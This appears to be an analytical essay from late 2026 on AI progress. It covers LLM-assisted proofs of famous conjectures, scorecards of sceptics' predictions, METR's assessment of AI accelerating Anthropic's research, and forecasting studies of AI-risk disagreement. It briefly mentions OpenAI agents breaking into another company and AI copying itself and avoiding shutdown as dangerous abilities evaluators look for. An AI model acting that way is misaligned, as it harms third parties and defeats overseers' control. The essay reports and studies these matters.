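In May 2026 Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that LLMs still couldn't produce real breakthroughs. That month an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946. Erdős thought that the number of pairs of points in a plane exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

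By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture concerns polynomial functions for which a calculation called the Jacobian determinant gives the same non-zero number everywhere. Such a function can be reversed near every point, and the conjecture says that a single polynomial function reverses it everywhere. A counterexample is easy to check by computing the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), judged that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find this one.

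The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was much longer, at about 17 million lines. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released the proof on 20 November, written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified it the next day, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Zvi reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines.

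Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler area of mathematics. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* explains that the older proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge replaced it with a chain of transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me" and admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

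These results count against the claim that LLMs only repeat their training data. But Alpöge chose the approach for the Riemann proof, so it is unclear whether LLMs can do such work without a person to steer them. People had also stated all three problems precisely decades earlier. ARC Prize plans to test what it calls the invention gap in early 2027, with a fourth version of its benchmark that uses tasks requiring a new idea.

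Success in mathematics does not establish how far a model's ability extends to other tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol was solving open problems in graph theory in the same month that it scored 7.8% on games most people can pick up in minutes. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called that score both scandalously bad and scandalously good, since the previous model had scored only 0.43%. He also observed that, on the current trend, models would beat the benchmark by the end of the year, and they did when run with the companies' own settings.

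### LeCun's answer about cars and children

LeCun's reply to Musk on 22 November, which NDTV quotes in full, was about this unevenness. He said there is still no level-5 autonomous driving, although companies have "billions of hours of training data", far more than any teenager gets. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training, and implied that robots fall short of cats too.

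He is right about level 5, the top of the car industry's scale, which means driving anywhere and in any conditions a person could manage. But level 4, driving without a human in a limited area or under limited conditions, has existed for years. Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to several other American cities. In 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, studied 56.7 million miles of its driverless trips. The cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would be expected to have on comparable roads.

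Self-driving cars seem to be safer than human drivers in the places where they operate, as one user pointed out in reply to LeCun. They still learned far less efficiently than a teenager, which was LeCun's main point. They also rely on laser sensors and detailed maps, so their success and their limits are both weak evidence about LLMs.

LeCun's claim about robots is stronger, and none of the replies that NDTV quotes disputes it. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that weren't in its training data. The model made frequent mistakes and can do far less than an eight-year-old, but it was built on a network pretrained on images and text, which suggests that the current approach has some use in robotics.

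LeCun infers from this that current architectures lack something basic. Another explanation is that driving allows very few mistakes. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, and a car can't attempt a junction a hundred times and keep the best attempt. A model that writes proofs can fail many times, because a proof checker discards the failures. A system could therefore reason well enough to prove theorems long before it was reliable enough to drive.

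Both sides expected AI to be better at some tasks than others. Forecasters attribute the gaps to tasks that developers haven't worked on yet, while sceptics take them as proof that each success needs its own training. The two explanations are compatible. A shortage of household robots is evidence against the forecasts only if the ability the robots lack is also needed for research on a computer.

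### Do current models still guess?

Marcus has predicted for years that LLMs would keep confidently stating falsehoods, and they do. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer to a factual question instead of declining to answer. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. The previous month, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

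These percentages leave out the questions a model gets right, so they are not overall error rates. If a model doesn't answer 40 out of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means about 24 wrong answers and 16 admissions of ignorance. At 4%, it would give one or two wrong answers.

Marcus's prediction has held, but architecture does not easily explain the difference in rates between companies. All four models are large language models, yet the worst rate is about 15 times the best. Kalai and colleagues' account fits better because it attributes the errors to scoring, which each company can change. A low rate may still have a drawback if the model also declines questions it would have answered correctly.

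### Scoring the sceptics' predictions

Around 2021, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini was fairly sure that a system trained to predict the next word would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. In *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, Carlini (2025) admitted that he had been wrong and asked other sceptics to name, in advance, something that LLMs would never be able to do. The last barrier he could think of was producing new knowledge, though he found this hard to define because new ideas usually apply old ones to different problems.

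LeCun predicted such a limit on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. He said everyone knows that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, but that no text explains this, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn it. Within about a year, ordinary chatbots could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun can reply that they had learned the right words without understanding the physics, but then we can no longer use his prediction to work out what such a system will fail to do.

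Yann LeCun was more accurate about timing. In April 2024, Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk* quoted him as saying that machines would surpass human intelligence eventually but "certainly not next year", and they did not do so in 2025. Observer reported that in June 2026 he told an audience there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year". It is too early to judge that prediction.

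Marcus publishes lists of predictions, which makes him easier to score than most. On 1 January 2025, he predicted that AGI would not arrive that year, that agents would get a lot of hype but remain unreliable outside narrow uses, and that no household robot would come close to the ones in cartoons. All three predictions were correct. He also thought the big AI companies' valuations could well start to fall in 2025, but OpenAI's more than tripled between October 2024 and October 2025.

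| Prediction | Made | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun: a model trained on text will never learn that an object moves with its table | January 2022 | Failed, if correct answers count |
| Marcus: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | March 2022 | Too vague, with no measure or date |
| Marcus: AI will not manage three of five set tasks by 2029 | June 2022 | Open |
| LeCun: AI will not surpass people next year | April 2024 | Held |
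| Chollet: OpenAI has delayed AGI by 5 to 10 years | June 2024 | Impossible to score without knowing what would have happened otherwise |
| Marcus: AI will not manage eight of ten set tasks by the end of 2027 | December 2024 | Open |
| Marcus: no AGI and no reliable general agents in 2025 | January 2025 | Held |
| Marcus: AI valuations could start to fall in 2025 | January 2025 | Failed |
| LeCun: no "country of geniuses" in 2027 | June 2026 | Open |

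The sceptics have mostly been right when they said that something wouldn't happen within a year or so, and they deserve some credit for that, because people such as Musk were publicly saying it would. But predictions that a single year won't bring dramatic change are usually right, so a string of correct ones doesn't show that LLMs have a capability ceiling. Only the sceptics' claims about what LLMs can never do bear on architecture, and those have done badly whenever they were specific enough to test.

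Marcus's two open bets are more demanding. In 2022 he offered to bet Musk $100,000 that AI wouldn't manage three of five tasks by 2029, but Musk never accepted. The tasks were to follow a film, reliably answer questions about a novel, cook in any kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description, and translate any published proof into a form a computer can check. Translating proofs looked very distant in 2022 but no longer does. Cooking in any kitchen is probably the task AI is least likely to manage by the deadline.

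Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accepted a bet with Marcus. If AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000, so he needs to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worth it. One task is to learn almost any new video game quickly, which looks much more achievable after ARC-AGI-3. Two others are to write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and Zvi judged in November 2026 that AI remains "remarkably bad" at writing. If AI fails at both, it must do all eight of the other tasks, which include writing biographies with no invented facts and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize.

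## If a new idea is needed, how soon it could be found

When a new model does what a critic said LLMs would never do, the critic can reply that the model is no longer just an LLM. The reply is sometimes fair, because the leading systems of 2026 combine a language model with reinforcement learning, tools, proof checkers and a harness. The reply also affects forecasts, because an idea that developers have already added causes no further delay.

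### What counts as the current architecture

Gary Marcus thinks these systems are the hybrids he has long called for. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he recommended combining neural networks with explicit symbols, stored knowledge and rules for reasoning, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI. In his July 2025 essay *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argued that companies had started to follow this advice without saying so, because their models did better once they could run code. A code interpreter is symbolic in Marcus's sense, since it applies the same rule to every number, even unusual ones.

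Capability forecasters tend to describe the same systems as an extension of the old method. The core network is still a transformer and still gets most of its knowledge from pretraining. Through reinforcement learning, it learns when to run a program, so nobody has to write rules for that.

Both sides can therefore cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as support. Marcus can say that nobody could have trusted 17 million lines from an LLM if Lean, a symbolic program, hadn't checked every step. The forecasters can say that Lean's checker accepts or rejects a proof but doesn't plan one. Lean has existed since 2013 and other proof checkers since the late 1960s, so the recent improvement must come mostly from the models. This doesn't refute Marcus, who never said the symbolic half had to be new.

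If Marcus is right that LLMs were missing symbols, their limits are less reassuring, because companies added symbols within a few years of the first popular chatbots, mostly by connecting existing software to their models. Marcus could reply that today's hybrids still lack the stored knowledge and the models of the world that he also asked for in 2020, but then the hybrids' successes would be weaker evidence that he was right.

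The forecasters have the opposite problem, because if "current methods" includes whatever AI companies do next, no discovery could show that current methods were insufficient. Even LeCun's JEPA would count as an extension of current methods once a company connected it to an LLM.

To test the claim that current architectures have a limit, people have to agree on a definition before they see the result, because the same proof leads to a different answer under each definition.

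| What the architecture includes | What the Riemann proof shows about it |
|---|---|
| A pretrained transformer that answers without tools | Very little, since the real system had much more |
| The same network after reinforcement learning, writing out its reasoning | It can work out long arguments, but a checker had to confirm them |
| That network in a general harness, with tools and a proof checker | It can solve a famous problem together with a mathematician |
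| All of these, plus weights that keep learning during use | Nothing about the added learning |

A testable version of the claim might be that, by the end of 2028, no system of the third kind will learn an unfamiliar office job as well as a typical new employee does in three months. A critic would also have to name the jobs, a maximum cost and a judge, and any customer would have to be able to use the same harness for any task. If a system passed only after developers let its weights keep updating, the critic would be right about the architecture. How much that mattered for the forecasts would depend on how long the change took.

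### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

AI might also shorten the search for whatever is missing. The most detailed evidence on this comes from Anthropic, where METR studied the company's internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). According to extracts Zvi published, METR's sources included benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of improvements in training methods, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

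METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had given a figure of 1.7 a few weeks earlier. METR's 1.9 is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

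METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, but considers this figure very uncertain. It is confident that the company did not simply increase its training compute faster than before. Luisa Rodriguez, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains METR's view that a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but not kept it going for so long. The timing also fits AI being a cause, since progress sped up at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours.

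So far AI has contributed mostly as an assistant. Anthropic reports that by August Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish, under human supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year. METR heard of early signs that Claude was making independent contributions to several parts of the training process, though none were major yet. METR also looked for shortages of computing power, data or algorithmic ideas that might stop the acceleration in the next 12 months and found no significant ones. It isn't confident in this conclusion, because its view changed several times during the visit.

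Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not settle the argument. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying the details could show competitors how to go faster. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but AI companies give it access to their models.

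The exact number matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a warning line at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI helped much, and the company has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time it reaches that line. In August the company said that its speed-up was below 2. Rodriguez reports that METR got 1.97 from the company's private data, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the line, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Anthropic has since told investors that it has crossed the line, basing this partly on what it expects from its next models.

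### Has progress really doubled?

Toby Ord thinks the published scores fit a smaller acceleration. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and a larger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. Treating Mythos as such a jump, Ord calculates that the underlying rate is only about 1.4 times the old one. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos and found that the scores also fit a slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one. With so few models, the estimates depend heavily on where one draws the lines.

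Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered that the scores were the only part of the analysis that Anthropic left in, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the hidden evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a reasonable reply to Ord, but to accept it, readers have to trust METR's reading of data that even METR and Anthropic found hard to interpret.

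Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Its acceleration looks smaller in comparison with other companies' models than with its own past models, and copying what others have found is easier than finding something new. Naam explains much of the public record this way. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the idea with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by the result.

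*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread by the blogger nostalgebraist, makes a more specific version of this objection. When OpenAI introduced reasoning models in 2024, the rate at which its models improved roughly doubled and then stayed at the new level. Anthropic's rate didn't change in 2024 but doubled in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor. Nobody credits OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which were still poor at the time, and Anthropic might have got the benefits of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later.

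This weakens one of METR's published arguments. If a new training method kept OpenAI progressing faster for a long time, the length of Anthropic's acceleration is not good evidence that AI is sustaining it. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. It says AI's share has grown since then, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing this.

OpenAI's own figures also raise doubts. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is only 17% faster, even though each OpenAI researcher's agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work every day, up from 0.5. The 17% is rough because the two versions of the index may differ, but it is well short of a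 doubling.

Another explanation for the acceleration is faster growth in spending and other inputs. According to Naam's summary, economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano found that this seems to account for much of it, though their analysis does not determine how much came from AI. This need not contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute, because a company can also buy more data, hire more people and run more experiments.

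Some of the possible errors would make METR's figure too low. Anthropic's mathematics scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, so the index seems to miss some of the progress. But the index measures tasks that are easy to check, and METR warns that progress on messier work may have been slower. Progress during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025, may also have been unusually slow.

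Anthropic's progress appears to have accelerated, partly because of AI. The doubling is much less certain, and the 80% figure even less so.

### How much faster are the researchers?

The AI Futures Project's estimate that AI makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast follows from METR's two numbers. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the extra speed is 0.9, and AI accounts for 80% of it:

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 1.7

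Ord's figure of 1.4 would give 1.3 instead. That is at the top of the range the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year and revised his views sharply after METR's report.

Individual researchers must have sped up by much more than overall progress, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. Suppose that each used to contribute half, and that training compute keeps growing at the old rate. To double overall progress, software must then supply 1.5 units instead of 0.5, so it has to improve three times as fast.

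Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally, and the supply of chips is fixed, the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour. Tripling the rate would therefore take nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that AI has multiplied labour by about 4 to 9, because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI didn't cause all of the speed-up. She then raises her best guess to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner. A factor of 10 here means that every researcher does ten days of work in one day, which is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers.

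Her first two steps are very sensitive to the starting figure. The table assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that software used to account for half of all progress.

| Overall progress, compared with before | Speed-up due to AI | Software progress must be | Researchers must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.2 | 1.5 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 1.4 (Ord) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3 |
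| 1.9 (Anthropic's index) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 |

Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls that its newest model made them about 12 times as productive, which Cotra notes is close to her estimate. METR considers these polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into answering them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company's engineers produced eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the real gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, inferred from the same figure that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree with his calculation, which assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

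A survey at OpenAI suggests a much smaller gain. The company asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of their computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, having agents is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as many staff (1/0.6). People who worked ten times as fast with agents should be willing to lose at least 90% of their team. The question was hypothetical, and people are reluctant to give up colleagues, but the difference is still hard to explain unless Anthropic's internal models are far better than OpenAI's.

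A randomised trial avoids relying on people's impressions. In the trial that METR (2026) began in August 2025, 57 developers, each paid $50 an hour, described each task in advance, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI for it. This design became less useful as agents spread and developers grew reluctant to work without them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by giving everyone AI. Participants all had the same task, speeding up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5.

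Each participant had eight hours of active work. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The speed-up over working without AI would be larger if Opus 4.6 helped at all. This is better evidence than a poll, but it covers only one task, whose result a computer can measure in seconds. Most of a researcher's difficult decisions are about what to work on, and participants in the pilot did not choose their task.

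### Can AI choose the right experiments?

Research taste includes choosing which problem to work on and deciding how to investigate it. *TastyBench*, an essay on how to measure research taste, uses the term "tactical taste" for the second skill, which involves designing experiments and interpreting their results.

The evidence on tactical taste is mixed. In P-Zero Research's preliminary results, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, but only on tasks with checkable answers. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle to plan experiments.

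Models are still fairly poor at judging which projects are worth doing. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers about 77% of the time. Fable 5, the best model tested, scored 60% at its highest effort and 48% at low effort; guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, so the test doesn't measure how well models would recognise an original idea from a person.

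OpenAI's researchers say people came up with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models. They also think they are still better than AI at choosing promising directions. But one pretraining researcher said an agent had suggested important ideas, and another wasn't at all sure people's advantage would last long.

### Zahavy's creative leap

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that language models lack an essential step in discovery. His paper *LLMs Can't Jump* takes its title from a letter that Albert Einstein wrote to his friend Maurice Solovine in 1952. Einstein described science as a loop in which a scientist starts with experience, leaps to a set of axioms, deduces consequences from them and checks those consequences against experience. He saw no logical path from the experience to the axioms.

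Zahavy says that LLMs are good at finding patterns in data and increasingly good at deduction, but that they cannot make the leap to a new hypothesis, which philosophers call abduction. His main example is general relativity. In 1907 Einstein imagined a man falling from a roof and realised that the man wouldn't feel his own weight. This led to the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent. Newton's theory already fitted nearly all the measurements, so a system that looked for a better fit to the data would have had little reason to replace it. Zahavy thinks Einstein's ability to imagine physical experience was essential, and that AI would need a realistic world model to do the same, which is similar to LeCun's remedy.

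The recent results in mathematics don't refute him, since people had already stated the problems and a mathematician chose the approach for the Riemann proof. An AI that was good at choosing experiments wouldn't refute him either, because experiments mostly check ideas, and a model could design excellent ones without ever producing a new set of axioms.

But general relativity may be a poor guide to how people find new AI designs. Researchers introduced attention in 2014 as an addition to translation systems that read sentences one word at a time. Three years later, a team at Google created the transformer by removing the word-by-word reading and keeping the attention. The design was largely a new arrangement of known parts, and the team could measure within days whether it worked by testing it on standard translation benchmarks. An AI system that is good at combining and testing ideas might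 have found it without an insight like Einstein's.

People can also come up with the new idea while AI does the rest. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company was finding promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude". If ideas are plentiful and testing them is the slow part, a model with no creativity could still make the search much shorter. Zahavy's argument is about what AI can't do alone, so it doesn't rule out a faster search by people using AI.

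### From refining a design to replacing it

Anthropic's index measures how fast the company improves transformers, so it could rise quickly for years without anybody getting closer to a different design. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better training data rather than new algorithms, and that a few algorithmic changes may account for much of the rest. Different statistical assumptions could change some existing estimates nearly tenfold.

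An earlier acceleration also seems to have been limited to work that developers had trained models to do. Epoch AI found that progress sped up with reasoning models in 2024 on three of its four measures. The exception was WeirdML, in which models must solve unusual machine learning problems with only five attempts and no outside tools. That is somewhat closer to inventing a method than most benchmarks are. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their training on such conditions, though it had too little earlier data to rule out an acceleration on WeirdML.

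The last change of design was important and easy to underestimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* says that replacing the LSTM, a 1997 network design, with the transformer made a huge difference, which grew with the size of the model. It relies on a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who tested the main algorithmic innovations at small scale. Together with others described in the literature, these innovations explained less than a 100-fold gain in efficiency, out of an estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023. Most of the missing gain appeared only when the researchers compared how LSTMs and transformers improve with size.

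This is a problem for automated research. AI agents can run thousands of small experiments cheaply, but an idea like the transformer shows much of its advantage only in large ones. An agent that picks whatever works best at small scale might discard the best new design. Human researchers face the same problem. Part of good research taste is judging which small results will hold up at scale, so AI could eventually help here too.

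We can put rough numbers on what the search might gain. Suppose that a new design would have taken 20 years to find at the old pace, which is the time between the LSTM and the transformer. If AI speeds up only a fraction f of the work, such as coding, testing and analysis, and makes that part s times as fast, the search takes

20 × (1 − f + f/s) years

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That part is twice as fast | That part is ten times as fast |
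|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 15 years | 11 years |
| 90% | 11 years | 4 years |

How much of the work assistants can speed up matters more than how fast they are. Even very fast assistants save only a few years if Zahavy is right that the leap is most of the work, but if most of it is testing, a basic change of design could arrive within the forecasters' decade. The 20-year figure is itself a guess. Counting from 2014, when attention, the transformer's most important part, appeared, gives only three years.

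Even if the sceptics are right about LLMs, they may already have proposed the idea that AI companies need. LeCun has described his architecture in detail, Sutton has long argued for learning from experience, and Marcus has called for hybrid systems since the 1990s. If one of these proposals supplies the missing idea, the remaining work is mostly engineering and testing, which AI speeds up most. A long delay is more likely if nobody has had the idea yet.

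Whether companies try these ideas soon depends on how they use their chips. While transformers keep improving at the current rate, a company that diverts a large training run to an unproven design risks falling behind its rivals, and faster progress increases that risk. Alexander expects companies to move their money and researchers to new ideas once scaling stops producing gains. While it lasts, the acceleration at Anthropic could therefore delay the search for a different design, but it could also produce tools that would make the search much faster once it begins.

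## Why informed researchers have not converged

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict uncertain events, tested whether people who study the same evidence on AI risk would come to agree. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who weren't, and had them examine their disagreement for eight weeks. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Risk Analysis*, 2025) reports that neither group changed its views much.

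### Eight weeks of argument

The concerned participants were all specialists recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement. The sceptics were two specialists and nine "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Everyone read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

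| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that beats people in over 95% of economically relevant fields of thought by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

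An existential catastrophe here means, roughly, human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The gap shrank by about five points, but many participants said their forecasts had changed for reasons other than the project's arguments.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap, because the groups could summarise each other's arguments well. However, the concerned group began its own summary with the point that survival requires many things to go right, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that the sceptics left this out when they described the concerned position.

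The groups largely agreed about capability, since both thought very powerful AI would probably arrive this century. They disagreed about what would follow, including how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for AI to kill everyone and how well society would respond. The sceptics' median answers imply that people would stay in charge for at least 350 years after AI had surpassed them at most kinds of thinking. The institute's researchers say they need to do more work to explain this result.

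The two groups' forecasts look much closer over a thousand years, but that question also covered milder outcomes, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The sceptics' 30%, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 3.5% a century, nearly 30 times their figure for existential catastrophe by 2100. They must therefore have expected most of the danger to come later, or to be less severe than extinction or collapse. Two people could agree on the thousand-year figure and still disagree about what governments should do this decade.

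The study is good evidence that long, careful discussion can fail to produce agreement, but it involved only 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly. It also began just after GPT-4 came out, so it can't show how the same sceptics would react to agents that break into another company, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

### Why no single question would have settled it

The institute also asked participants for cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates the most. On average, resolving one of the best cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between estimates, or 1.2 points out of 22.7 for the median pair.

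Researchers still disagree partly for a mathematical reason. If two people assign the same probabilities to a question's possible answers, neither can expect learning the answer to bring their views closer on average, because someone who expects to become more worried should be more worried already. To be a useful crux, a question must therefore matter to both people, and they must expect different answers.

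Few questions met both conditions. The concerned group cared most about whether alignment research would succeed, while the sceptics cared most about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. One question that mattered to both groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would see such a finding as confirming arguments they had considered too theoretical. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if several more years of progress passed without one.

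Questions about progress on many AI capabilities and about AI's near-term effect on the economy were poor cruxes. Much of the public argument is about these questions, but even a clear answer might barely change people's estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe.

AI researchers are probably not unusual in failing to converge. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked with their opponents on other topics. About 34% reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory, but they often better understood where it applied.

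### Whose forecasts have been better?

If one side had clearly forecast better, others would have a reason to trust it. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out with a tournament in 2022, in which 169 specialists and superforecasters made predictions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of 172 questions that have been resolved so far. Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

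| AI result | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance specialists gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

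The specialists gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. All four results depended on how quickly language models improved, so they should count as little more than one piece of evidence for the specialists' view of AI progress. If they had been independent, we could have multiplied these ratios, and the evidence would have favoured that view by about 65 to 1.

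Outside AI, specialists expected too much progress. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate. Specialists may simply tend to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened in AI but not in hydrogen.

Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's estimates of existential risk. This is limited evidence, since someone could score well by being right about other subjects, such as carbon capture. Still, nobody can use this tournament to show that better forecasters are more or less worried about AI.

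More recent forecasts of AI in mathematics were even less accurate. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) collects several of them. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems with a prize of $1 million each, in about 2054. AI solved one of the seven in September 2026, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November.

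The institute's expert panel, which began in 2025, came closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported a median chance of 60% that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The 277 experts who answered included 63 computer scientists and 57 people from industry, and the rest were economists and staff at policy think tanks (Forecasting Research Institute, *Wave 2*, 2025).

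Todd concludes that superforecasters underestimated AI the most over the previous 18 months, that experts also underestimated it, and that only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic. When those leaders said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18. Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, so he isn't a neutral judge, but he also lists his own mistakes. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

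This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that AI is about to slow down. It is much weaker evidence about catastrophe, because none of these forecasts was about whether people would lose control of AI. Most forecasters, including Todd, also correctly expected AI to have little effect on total output and employment by now.

### What the panel said in 2026

The panel's experts have raised their expectations, but slowly. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, with electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among the 264 people who had also answered nine months earlier, experts raised their forecasts by an average of 0.2 levels and superforecasters by 0.39. About three quarters stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

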